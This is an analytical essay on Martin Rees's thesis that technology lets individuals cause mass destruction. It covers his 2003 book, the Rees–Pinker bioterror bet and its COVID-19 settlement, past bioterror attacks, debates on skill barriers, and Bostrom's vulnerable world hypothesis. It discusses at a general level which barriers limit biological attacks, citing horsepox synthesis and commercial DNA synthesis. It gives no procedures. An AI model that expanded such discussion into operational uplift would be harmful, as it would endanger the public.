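# Martin Rees's thesis that technology democratizes destructive power

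## What Rees argued in 2003

Martin Rees, a British cosmologist, is known outside astronomy for warning that advancing technology steadily increases the harm one person or small group can cause, by malice or by mistake. When he published this thesis, he was a professor at Cambridge and Astronomer Royal, an honorary title. According to Nautilus, he later became president of the Royal Society and a member of the House of Lords. His warning combines several claims that need separate evidence. A reader can accept that dangerous capability is spreading and still doubt that anyone will use it, or that defences will fail to keep up.

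*Our final hour* (2003) covers much more than the thesis. It discusses nuclear war, engineered viruses, self-replicating nanomachines, physics experiments that might go catastrophically wrong, asteroid impacts and environmental damage, and ends with life beyond Earth. Basic Books published it in the United States, and Heinemann published it in Britain as *Our Final Century* on 1 May 2003. In a lecture, *The world in 2050 and beyond* (2014), Rees recalled that the British publisher deleted the question mark he had wanted in the title, and that the American publisher changed the title altogether because "Americans seek instant gratification".

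### How biology differs from the bomb

Rees sets out the core of the argument in the prologue, which the bookseller eCampus reprints. He starts with nuclear weapons, noting that some experts put the cumulative risk of all-out war during the Cold War as high as fifty percent. But the bomb stayed in few hands because it needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large industrial plants that other states can find and watch. Rees said in the 2014 lecture that a clandestine H-bomb is hard to make.

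Biotechnology and computing have no such bottleneck. In a later interview, Harvard Gazette's *Crunch Time for the Human Race*, Rees said that these technologies are hard to control because they need only small, widely dispersed facilities. The equipment is also dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses, a point made in a HuffPost essay in wording Rees also used elsewhere. An inspector who finds a uranium enrichment plant gets some idea of its owner's options, but would learn very little from a fermenter and a DNA synthesizer because a vaccine developer would own the same machines.

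Campbell (2003), in *Our Final Century*, summarized Rees as expecting thousands or even millions of people to gain the ability to make biological or chemical agents, with the computer virus as the model for what would follow. Just before publication, a diary item in Times Higher Education passed on a report that Rees had said ordinary individuals would hold power comparable to that of nuclear-armed states in 20 to 25 years. In the prologue, he says only that this is conceivable.

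One of the book's examples is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members went to Africa in the 1990s to look for the Ebola virus and failed to find it. King (2003), in *Worst possible scenarios*, took from the book that such a group would no longer need to travel, because it could order the ingredients, including pieces of DNA, over the internet and assemble the virus in a home laboratory. This assumes that people who can order the ingredients can also do the rest of the work, which is harder. How many people could do it depends on how much tacit knowledge it requires, meaning practical skill that is learned by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey.

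Rees assumes little about motive, and he does not think that people are getting worse. In *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with Vision about the book, he said that a small fraction of people have always had destructive propensities, but that the damage any one of them could do was limited. Without that limit, the same small fraction becomes much more dangerous. His example in the prologue is a "fanatic or social misfit" with the mindset of people who write computer viruses, rather than an organized network. He argues that every country has a few such people, and that the technologies will become so powerful that "even one could well be too many".

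By 2014 Rees thought that extremist groups with definite political aims probably would not release a pathogen, because nobody can predict where it will spread. A fanatic who believed the planet had a few billion people too many would not be deterred by this, and Rees called such a person his worst nightmare. Setting the political groups aside is a real concession, because they include most of the terrorist organizations that people had in mind in 2003. The remaining group is much smaller and stranger, so the argument depends more on how many people have access.

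Rees also thinks a single attack could do damage out of proportion to its death toll, as it would have to do to threaten a civilization. Shortly before the book came out, he argued in Times Higher Education that media coverage and the knowledge that nobody could prevent a repeat would amplify the economic and psychological impact until "society corrodes and regresses". In the 2014 lecture, he pointed out that English villages went on functioning in the 14th century when the Black Death killed half their people. A modern society, in his view, could break down once its hospitals overflowed, which would happen while the fatality rate was still a fraction of one percent.

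Some sceptics at the time doubted that a release would lead to catastrophe. In a July 2003 *Wired* essay, summarized in The Wilson Quarterly's *The End Is Here!*, the journalist Gregg Easterbrook pointed to two Soviet accidents. Weaponized smallpox escaped at Aralsk in 1971 and killed three people, and a 1979 release near Sverdlovsk killed 68. No epidemic followed either accident. Aralsk is better evidence than Sverdlovsk, where the agent was anthrax, which hardly ever passes from person to person. But a smallpox vaccine already existed, and there might not be one for an engineered virus.

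### Terror and error

Half of Rees's argument doesn't depend on malicious intent. He coined the word "bioerror" for an accidental biological disaster with the effect of a terror attack. In the prologue he describes accidents as "even more worryingly" possible than attacks, and gives as examples the unintended creation or release of a fast-spreading pathogen and a devastating software error. He adds that such accidents can happen in well-regulated institutions.

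Competent, well-meaning people can cause disasters by mistake, so a government cannot concentrate only on the disaffected few who might cause them deliberately. Neither the threat of punishment nor a check on people's politics will prevent mistakes. Training and containment standards, which terrorists would ignore, can reduce accidents.

Both of Rees's worries later arose over the same experiments. In 2012, research groups in Wisconsin and at Erasmus University in the Netherlands showed that it was surprisingly easy to make an influenza virus both virulent and transmissible. They came under pressure to redact details when they published, and in October 2014 the US government stopped funding work of this kind. Rees described the concern as partly that the results would help terrorists, and partly that a laboratory would repeat the experiments without the highest safety standards and accidentally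 release a pathogen.

### Millions of fingers on the button

Rees takes the prologue's central image from nuclear strategy. Under mutually assured destruction, each superpower held back because it would not survive the other's retaliation. Strategists also imagined a Doomsday machine, a deterrent so terrible that no fully rational leader would set it off. Deterrence of this sort works, if at all, on a handful of known people who want to go on living. Rees asks the reader to imagine instead "millions of independent fingers on the button of a Doomsday machine". A single irrational act or mistake would then be enough to kill everyone.

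Rees immediately qualifies this, writing that such an extreme situation may be too unstable ever to arise, just as a very tall house of cards is possible in theory but impossible to build. He doesn't say in the prologue what kind of collapse would come first. According to Campbell, he offers the bleak comfort that if the near-term fears came true, technology would never advance far enough for anyone to need to worry about supercomputers or nanomachines. A more hopeful reading is that governments and scientists would become alarmed early and restrict access. Either way, the prediction that matters in practice is the less extreme one, that long before anyone has Doomsday power, and perhaps within a decade of 2003, some individuals would be able to cause events on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the day.

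A small calculation brings out the structure of the argument. It is a reconstruction, not Rees's own, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that N people have the means to cause a disaster, and that each has the same chance q of causing one in any given year, independently of all the others. The chance that one person gets through one year without causing a disaster is 1 − q. Over T years this has to happen N × T times in a row, so the chance of at least one disaster is

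1 − (1 − q)^(NT)

When q is very small, this is nearly the same as 1 − e^(−qNT). The risk therefore depends only on the product qNT, which is the number of disasters to expect over the period. For a period of ten years:

| People with access (N) | Yearly chance for each (q) | Expected disasters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 10 | over 99.99% |
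| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 | about 63% |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 0.01 | about 1% |

Individuals are equally dangerous in the top two rows, but having a thousand times as many people turns a remote possibility into a near certainty. Making the average person ten times safer still leaves the probability above 50%. To bring it back to 1%, q has to fall a thousandfold, matching the rise in N. Risk also accumulates over time. Rees makes this point about nuclear weapons in the prologue, where he says that a threat that looks modest year by year mounts up over decades.

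The result depends on the million chances being independent. They are not independent if one safeguard protects everybody, because it either holds or fails for all of them. In the extreme case, where protection fails each year for all million or for none, the ten-year risk drops to about one in 100,000. Real conditions lie somewhere between full independence and this extreme, and imitation complicates them further, since one attack may prompt others.

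The other assumption is that q does not fall as fast as N rises. Most of the disagreement is about this assumption, which cannot be settled by arithmetic. The term q covers both the chance that a person attempts an attack or makes a mistake and the chance that the attempt or accident gets past existing defences. Someone who accepts everything Rees says about the spread of technology can still reject his conclusion by arguing that the people gaining access are mostly harmless, or that vaccines, disease surveillance and controls on materials improve as quickly as access widens.

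### The fifty-fifty estimate

Rees put the chance that "our present civilisation" would last until 2100 at "no better than fifty-fifty". This is the book's most quoted sentence and the one people most often get wrong, as he was not giving the odds of human extinction. King told *Spectator* readers that humankind had no more than a 50-50 chance of surviving another hundred years, and Penguin encouraged the mistake by subtitling *Our Final Century* "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival". The philosopher A. C. Grayling came closer in *Apocalypse Now*, where he gave humankind about a 50 per cent chance of getting through the century, "at least without one or more major catastrophes".

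Rees has corrected the record more than once. He told Vision that he meant a 50 percent chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it unlikely that everyone would be wiped out. In 2014 he said of the book that he "didn't think we'd wipe ourselves out", but thought we would be lucky to avoid devastating setbacks. He did not expect extinction in either account, but both are a little milder than his original sentence. A civilization might suffer a terrible setback and recover, and it is unclear whether that would count as failing to survive.

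Reviewers objected to the number. The Independent's review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, called it eye-catching but "pretty much guesswork", given the nature of the dangers. Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, thought readers would remember earlier apocalypses that never came, and had more faith than Rees in human ingenuity once people recognize a problem. Rees answered in the Vision interview that those who find him too pessimistic are in denial about the growing power of individuals and small groups.

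The charge of guesswork is fair, because Rees offers no calculation for the odds of survival he gives in the prologue. Those odds cover everything that might bring civilization down, including war between states and environmental damage, so they do not measure the danger from individuals. The thesis therefore does not depend on them, and someone who put the odds at 95% could still agree that the harm one person can do is rising.

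### Remedies that Rees doubted

Several reviewers found the book better at describing dangers than at offering solutions, though Rees did consider some. One was to reduce the number of people with a grievance, which according to the Independent's reviewer meant narrowing the gap between rich and poor. Rees told Vision he hoped society would evolve so that fewer people are disaffected. In the formula, this lowers only the part of q that comes from malice, and the reduction would have to be large.

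Of Rees's remedies, surveillance caught the reviewers' attention. Campbell took Rees's main suggestion to be that people may have to accept vastly more intrusive monitoring, with a loss of personal freedom that Rees seemed ready to contemplate. The Independent's reviewer compared it to what only police states had previously imposed. Surveillance does follow from Rees's argument, because if nobody can tell in advance which one of a million people will act, and the equipment gives no clue, a state that wants to prevent every attack has to watch everybody. Tickell, a former diplomat, doubted this whole class of measures and thought that those meant to detect and limit terrorism create almost as many problems as they solve.

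King reports that throughout the book Rees also implores scientists to work responsibly and with possible misuse in mind, and Rees told Vision that they have an obligation to be open with the public about risks as well as opportunities. Some biologists had gone further in the 1970s, when a group led by Paul Berg called for a moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments, in which researchers splice genes from different organisms, and drew up guidelines. Rees judged in 2014 that the group had perhaps been too cautious, but he found the example encouraging. He doubted that anyone could repeat it, because the research community had become far larger and more international and faced more commercial pressure.

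Rees argued that nobody could enforce formal rules worldwide, any more than anybody can enforce the drug laws. According to Universe Today's *Book Review*, he argued in the book that for every country that bans a line of genetic research, another will be happy to support it. Regulators also would not know what to ban because, as Rees told Vision, scientists cannot predict how others will apply their work, and the same discovery has benign and harmful uses.

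In *End of the world?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the physicist Robert Park quoted Rees's call for a "circumspect attitude" to innovations with even a small chance of catastrophe, and replied that slowing science also carries a risk. He pointed out that if HIV had appeared a decade earlier, doctors could not have identified the infection before the full symptoms of AIDS developed, and the epidemic would have been far worse. This is a good objection to a general slowdown. It is weaker against restrictions on a few kinds of experiment, though Rees doubted that even those would work.

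Rees's best-known predecessor was Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in 2000. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics differ from the weapons of the 20th century because they do not require rare materials or large facilities, so knowledge alone could enable individuals to cause mass destruction. Rees draws almost the same contrast, and he mentions Joy in the book with evident approval (Fourmilab, 2003). But Joy proposed relinquishment, a collective decision not to pursue the most dangerous kinds of knowledge, while Rees expected that someone would pursue them anyway.

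## The wager with Steven Pinker and the record of attacks

In 2002, the year before the book came out, Rees posted a prediction on Long Bets, a website where people stake money on long-range forecasts. He predicted that a single case of bioterror or bioerror would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning by 31 December 2020. In 2017 the Harvard cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, who had written two books about the long decline of violence, poverty and disease, took the other side. Rees (2021) wrote in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an essay the two men presented as a joint account, that the stake was $400 and that he fervently hoped to lose.

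Press accounts of the stakes differ. UnHerd reported that Rees stood to win $400, while the science writer Matt Ridley expected the loser to pay that sum. Gwern explains in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that both sides must stake the same amount, at least $200 each, and that the winnings go to the winner's chosen charity. Two minimum stakes would total $400.

The word "casualties" has caused more confusion. Under the detailed terms, the count excludes indirect deaths and ideally includes people who need hospital treatment. Yet Ostertag's April 2020 blog post *All We Have Is Each Other* compared the 211,533 Covid-19 deaths so far with the bet's one million, and Ridley also counted only deaths. Under the actual terms, a pathogen that hospitalized a million people but killed very few of them would have won Rees the bet.

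UnHerd also gave the bet's timeframe as 2017 to 2020, although Rees's prediction had been open since 2002. Long Bets requires even odds, so the shorter window gave Pinker good terms whether or not Rees was right about technology. If an event has a 50% chance of happening within 18 years, and the risk is the same every year, the yearly chance is a little under 4%. Someone who held that view in 2002 and then saw 15 years pass without the event should have put the chance for the remaining three or four years at 11 to 14%. Rees thought the risk was growing, which puts more of it in the later years, but even if it grew steadily from zero, the chance would be only about one in five.

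### Pinker's case and Rees's reply

Two of the reasons Pinker gave on Long Bets concern the people who make predictions. People think a disaster is probable when they can easily imagine it, and "moral market forces" favour gloomy predictions because audiences see pessimists as serious and responsible and optimists as naive. Pinker listed forecasts that had not come true, including nuclear war between the superpowers, the Y2K computer bug, the population bomb and weekly attacks on the scale of 11 September 2001.

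This is a reason to discount confident predictions of doom, though it doesn't show by how much. Nuclear war is also an awkward item on the list, because it could have been quite likely, as Rees believed it was, even though it did not happen.

Pinker next argued from base rates that an extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened is unlikely to happen. That reasoning is sound as long as the causes of such events stay the same, but Rees's thesis is that they are changing. Still, it is fair to ask Rees for evidence of that change. If individuals are becoming more dangerous, smaller attacks ought to be getting worse well before any attack causes a million casualties.

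Pinker's strongest argument is that there are few possible culprits. He argued that few people want senseless destruction, since otherwise every city would have daily bombings and sabotage, and that only a fraction of those few have the knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline to engineer a superbug.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million of the world's 8 billion people, or 8,000 people, would be willing to release a pandemic pathogen. If one in ten thousand of them is able to do it, the expected number who are both willing and able is 0.8. If better tools and training raise the able fraction to one in a hundred, the expected number rises to 80 without any change in people's motives. Pinker's argument therefore holds only while few people have the skill.

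The multiplication also assumes that willingness and skill are unrelated. The true number would be lower if years of scientific training weed out people who want to kill at random, and higher if working in a laboratory sometimes gives people grievances.

In the joint essay, Pinker observes that an evil genius working alone rarely achieves a technological feat, and that complex plots tend to fail because of mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance. Rees answers that even one success is too many if the damage spreads around the world.

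He also replies more generally that rare extreme events cause most of the total harm, so a long run of good years can be misleading. He compares this with finance, where a sudden loss can wipe out many years of gradual gains. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that biological accidents and attacks kill 100 people in an ordinary year, but that each year carries a 1% chance of a disaster that kills 10 million. The long-run average is about 100,000 deaths a year. Yet someone observing for 20 years has an 82% chance of seeing no disaster, and would then put the average at 100.

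Pinker accepts that wars and pandemics follow distributions of this kind, in which catastrophes are unlikely but not astronomically unlikely. He disagrees with Rees about how unlikely this one is. Rees's reply cannot settle that disagreement, because quiet years are not evidence of danger, even if they are only weak evidence of safety.

### Covid-19 and the settlement

In 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic easily passed the threshold. The terms excluded natural outbreaks, so the outcome depended on where the virus came from. When Rees and Pinker conferred by email in the first week of January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to humans, which would have made Pinker the winner. But the two men agreed at once that they could not dismiss the possibility of a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. They put off settling the bet, and in June 2021 they wrote that it might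 never be settled.

According to Ridley, Rees and Pinker agreed in 2022 on a deadline and a test. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. The test came from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that had a fixed criterion and deadline. In *Betting men*, a letter to *The Spectator*, Pinker (2024) explained that neither man had foreseen an event whose cause was so unclear, and that their original terms were too vague to settle the bet.

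The Metaculus question *health agencies to claim lab escape by 25* (2020) resolved to No on 2 January 2025, so Pinker won under the agreed rule. By then, forecasters on the site had put the chance of a Yes at 1%.

Under the rule, the outcome depended on statements by health agencies, and Ridley, who believes in a laboratory leak, complained that most of them would never make one. The list included China's health agency and Public Health England, which no longer existed. Assessments by intelligence services did not count, although the FBI had already judged a laboratory origin more likely. Late in 2024 Ridley asked Rees and Pinker what they thought. Rees said the odds had tilted towards a laboratory. Although he had won the bet, Pinker gave that explanation a probability of 0.6, while remaining uncertain. In his letter he agreed that winning did not settle the scientific question.

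The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved. In June 2025 an advisory group of 27 experts concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggests a spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. But when WHO (2025) announced the report, it said that "all hypotheses must remain on the table". China had not handed over hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories.

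Supporters of a leak rely mainly on circumstantial evidence. Ridley points to a grant proposal, in which the Wuhan institute was a partner, to give bat coronaviruses a feature that helps a virus enter cells. A related coronavirus with that feature appeared in Wuhan in 2019, and nobody has found infected animals that could have passed it to people. However, the US defence research agency DARPA rejected the proposal, and no one has shown that the work went ahead.

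The White House's *Lab Leak* site (2025) presents a laboratory origin for COVID-19 as established. According to Dominican Republic Post's *US Senate's Fauci hearing renews COVID origin debate but reveals little* (2026), Joel Wertheim, a professor of medicine in San Diego, has called two of the site's main claims false. The first is that the virus has a characteristic not found in nature, but other coronaviruses have it. The second is that all cases stem from a single introduction into humans, but two studies from 2022 found at least two introductions. The Senate hearing of July 2026 produced no new evidence on the origin.

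If proof of a leak from the Wuhan institute emerged, Rees would deserve to have won the bet, but the leak would only partly support his thesis. The institute is a large state laboratory with trained staff, so an accident there would not show that individuals had gained power. It would support his argument about error, since a handful of researchers would have harmed the whole world by mistake. But that may have been possible long before modern biotechnology. In 1977 an influenza strain that had vanished in the 1950s came back and spread worldwide, and many virologists suspect that it escaped from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If they are right, a bioerror on roughly this scale had already happened when Pinker wrote that there was no precedent.

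Pinker's win is also weak evidence against Rees's thesis, because the harm one person can do might have grown a hundredfold between 2002 and 2020 and still have fallen far short of a million casualties.

### What attackers have managed to do

Rees also predicted that by about 2013 individuals might be able to match the worst terrorist attacks of the day, a lower threshold than the wager's. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,977 people and required 19 hijackers backed by an organization.

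Biological attacks have come nowhere near that. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in Oregon with salmonella, hoping to keep voters at home during a local election. They made 751 people ill and killed none. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and some trained scientists, and it wanted to kill on a large scale. It tried botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s, but is not known to have killed anyone with either. It then turned to sarin, a chemical nerve agent, and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

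The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, one person carried out the deadliest of these biological attacks, as Rees feared. But Ivins was an expert with decades of experience in a government laboratory, not the kind of amateur Rees describes in his prologue.

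Lone actors have killed many more people by other means:

| Event | Means | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| Daegu subway, February 2003 | Arson | 192 |
| Oslo and Utøya, 2011 | Bomb and guns | 77 |
| Germanwings flight 9525, 2015 | Airliner crashed by its co-pilot | 149, besides the co-pilot |
| Nice, 2016 | Truck | 86 |
| Las Vegas, 2017 | Guns | 60 |

The Daegu fire, a few months before Rees's book came out, killed more people than any later attack in the table. None of those later attacks killed a tenth as many people as the hijackers of 2001, and none depended on a technology that was new in 2003. The economist Robin Hanson later asked for a trend, and a handful of cases is too few to establish one. They do show that the smaller attacks have not grown as one would expect if individuals had already become much more dangerous.

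The 2015 Germanwings crash is the closest to what Rees had in mind, because a complex technology let one man, the co-pilot, kill 149 others. He locked the captain out using a defence against hijackers, the reinforced cockpit door that airlines adopted after 2001.

The prediction failed as a forecast of what individuals would do by 2013. But Rees had written about what they would be able to do, and a list of attacks does not show abilities that nobody used. Assessing that claim requires asking how hard such an attack is to carry out.

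### How far skill limits the spread

Two scholars of weapons programmes have argued that making a biological weapon is much harder than Rees supposed, because so much of the work depends on tacit knowledge. One of them, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, studied the Soviet and American programmes, the covert ones in Iraq and South Africa, and Aum Shinrikyo in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Money, equipment and documents did not guarantee success in any of them. The necessary skill belonged to teams that had worked together for years, and it passed from one team to another slowly and mostly in person. Secrecy slowed this further, because people could not easily learn from colleagues they were not allowed to talk to. These obstacles are greater for a terrorist group, which has to be more secretive than a state, and for a lone attacker, who has no team.

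Kathleen Vogel reached a similar view in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) by studying experiments that had caused alarm. In 2002 researchers in New York State announced that they had built a poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, and many commentators concluded that terrorists could soon do the same. Vogel interviewed the scientists and found that the result depended on laboratory techniques that even trained people struggled to reproduce from the written method.

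These studies dispute the first step in Rees's argument, that capability spreads. They accept that information and machines are spreading, but not that ability follows automatically. Aum's failure fits this view well. More recently, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* counted specialized laboratory skill among the barriers that make a lone attacker very unlikely to succeed with an epidemic virus. It left open whether AI could supply that skill.

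The usual reply is that skill barriers fall as tools improve. The first draft of the human genome came out of a $3 billion project, and by 2021, as Rees noted in the essay with Pinker, sequencing a person's genome cost less than $1,000. Writing DNA, which matters more to an attacker than sequencing it, has also become much cheaper. Companies now do for a fee work that once took a researcher months at the bench, and customers who buy the finished product don't need the skill to make it themselves.

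The most troubling example is from 2018, when a team in Edmonton reported synthesizing horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. The project reportedly cost about $100,000. Its success implied that someone could make smallpox too. Until then, smallpox had seemed secure because the only known stocks were in two guarded laboratories. Some scientists questioned whether the experiment was justified, and others thought the team should have kept the findings to itself.

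The horsepox work shows that a small university group can now do what once seemed to require a state. It is weaker evidence about amateurs, because David Evans, who led the team, had spent much of his career on poxviruses. The work makes this capability available to people like Evans and his colleagues, of whom there are perhaps thousands.

Rees had written on Long Bets that by 2020 there would be "thousands – even millions" of people capable of causing a biological catastrophe. Those two figures imply very different risks. If one capable person in a million is willing to attack, the expected number of attackers is 0.005 among 5,000 capable people and five among 5 million. The evidence on tacit knowledge suggests that the number of capable people in 2020 was much closer to thousands than to millions.

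## How Bostrom made the argument more exact

The number of people who could cause a biological catastrophe may be small only because the known methods are difficult. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if someone discovered an easy method. Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, circulated the paper in 2018 and published it in the journal *Global Policy* in November 2019.

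Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He attributes this to luck and adds that nobody can put a ball back.

Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that a bomb needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, instead of scarce uranium or plutonium. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without explaining why, which would have spread the secret. If the US government had banned nuclear physics, idle physicists would have worked out the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery themselves. Governments might then have confiscated glass and batteries,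 but some people would have hidden them.

Nihilists, extortionists and people acting out of curiosity would have destroyed many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the survivors live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more. This history differs from the real one by only one fact of physics, which nobody knew when Szilard had his idea.

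### The hypothesis and its terms

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. A world in that condition has three features:

- Preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99% of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
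- Global governance is limited. States have no reliable way to solve worldwide coordination problems, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as losing 15% of the world's population, or more than half of global GDP for over a decade. In 2019, 15% of the population was more than a billion people, so the threshold is over a thousand times the million casualties in Rees's wager.

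Rees's thesis corresponds to what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, or "easy nukes". In this scenario, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more damage a single use does, the less easy the technology has to be. If each use destroys one city, hundreds of people may have to act, though they don't need to coordinate. If one use can spread around the world, a single success may be enough. Bostrom thinks synthetic biology could produce a discovery that "suddenly democratizes mass destruction".

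Bostrom describes three other types. In Type-2a, a technology gives powerful states an incentive to use it destructively. In Type-2b, a technology leads many people to each do a little damage, which adds up to devastation. In Type-0, a technology carries a hidden danger that ordinarily careful people overlook.

### Where Rees and Bostrom differ

Rees describes a gradual trend, while Bostrom makes a conditional claim about a threshold, so either could be right without the other. The harm one person can do might rise for centuries without ever reaching a billion deaths, which would fit Rees's thesis but not Bostrom's hypothesis. The hypothesis could be true without a gradual trend if that harm stayed flat until a single discovery sharply raised it. It could even be true because of states or markets alone, with no individual ever gaining much power.

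Bostrom's definition of a Type-1 vulnerability also combines three claims that Rees's readers can accept or reject separately: that capability spreads, that someone will use it and that defences will fail. If nobody would use a technology, or if a good defence existed, devastation would not be extremely likely and the world would not be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense. His hypothesis is therefore more precise than Rees's thesis, but harder to establish.

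Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks the evidence makes it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Rees was bolder, and made a dated prediction and bet money on it.

Accidents make up half of Rees's case but have no clear place in Bostrom's scheme. Type-1 depends on people who intend harm, and Type-0 depends on a danger that nobody recognized in advance. A laboratory that accidentally releases a virus it knows to be deadly fits neither type.

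Bostrom does not cite Rees in the paper or thank him in the acknowledgements. The two men knew each other's work, since Rees wrote the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. But that does not show that the hypothesis came from Rees. On this evidence, Rees is a precursor who had published much of the Type-1 argument 15 years earlier.

Contributors to the EA Forum trace the idea further back, to the philosopher Bertrand Russell's House of Lords speech of November 1945. LessWrong's *vulnerable world hypothesis* reprints a passage in which Russell imagined St Paul's and the British Museum as heaps of rubble surrounded by corpses, and argued that the world had to abolish war, because making it rare was not enough. He also forecast the fusion bomb in the speech, according to McMaster University's *Volumes of The Collected Papers of Bertrand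 Russell*. Russell anticipated Bostrom's concern with weak global governance, but he described the danger of war between states, so he is a weaker precursor of the argument about individuals.

### How long a civilization might last

Neither Rees nor Bostrom calculated how long a civilization would survive once many people could end it. The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, did so with two variables. E is the number of individuals, groups or states able to end civilization, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The chance that civilization survives for y years is

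(1 − P)^(Ey)

This expression has the same structure as the earlier reconstruction of Rees's argument, with E in place of N and P in place of q. Setting it equal to one half and solving for y gives a median survival time of about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years. If a million people have the means and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of using them in a year, the median is about 700 years.

Sotos estimated how large E might become by counting the people who wrote scientific papers indexed under "genetic techniques" between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.5 million, almost 180,000 of whom had written at least five such papers. He acknowledges that far fewer were engineering organisms, so the count suggests how many people a new method might empower, not how many are dangerous now. The model represents Rees's thesis as growth in E. If E grows by 1% a year, a median survival time of 600 years falls to about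 190.

Sotos's main assumptions are that people act independently, that E and P stay constant, and that the first use always ends civilization. The last assumption is very strong, because a first attack might kill millions and still leave governments able to tighten controls, which would lower both E and P.

Sotos also argues that allowing P to vary around its average would only shorten the survival time. That is true if some people are more dangerous than others, but not if everyone shares the same P and nobody knows its value. Suppose P is equally likely to be zero or two in a billion. The average is still one in a billion, but with a million people the chance of lasting 700 years rises from 50% to about 62%, and it never falls below 50% over any period. Doubt about whether the world is vulnerable at all is doubt about a shared P, so a single median lifespan can make the outlook seem more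 certain than it is.

### The missing trend

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in November 2018 in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Many people in the technology world were warning that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking and financial crashes. Hanson was sceptical because he had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these methods.

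Bostrom quoted two people who had looked for a trend in how much damage small actors can do. The technology writer Kevin Kelly had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could not kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, had plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

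The record of attacks since 2003 fits Kelly's claim, though it leaves out abilities that nobody used. Sandberg's comparison is of little use for contagious diseases, because a virus that kills ten million people costs no more to release than one that kills ten. One discovery could therefore change the lethality per dollar enormously.

The missing trend counts more heavily against Rees than against Bostrom, because the steady increase Rees describes should be visible before a disaster. Easy nukes would have given no warning, because the number of people able to destroy a city would have been zero until the discovery and perhaps millions soon afterwards. Bostrom's hypothesis therefore survives Hanson's objection, but only because it predicts so little about the years before a disaster, which also makes it hard to find evidence against it.

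### Whether simple recipes for ruin exist

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen agrees that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, since it concerns all possible future technologies. He thinks much of the disagreement is about whether "recipes for ruin" exist, meaning simple, easily followed instructions for immense destruction that are nearly impossible to control. He proposes a rough opposite to Bostrom's hypothesis, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely even if policing and governance stay as they are.

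One argument for a friendly world is that if catastrophe were easy to cause, it would already have happened by chance and nobody would be here. Nielsen replies that even over billions of years, chance has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas someone who understands the science can search for the dangerous ones directly.

Nielsen also describes an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Ordinary fires cannot burn there, so its inhabitants have never seen one. But a little oxygen and a strong spark would ignite the magnesium, which can go on burning in carbon dioxide, and the fire would spread across the sands. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this until they understood a lot of chemistry, and by then starting the fire would be trivial. He has made only basic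 checks of the chemistry.

The example shows that people could live in a vulnerable world without suspecting it, but not that they probably do, because people in a friendly world could invent the same kind of story. Nielsen's case therefore supports Bostrom's modest claim that confidence in safety is unreasonable, but does not establish how likely it is that a recipe exists.

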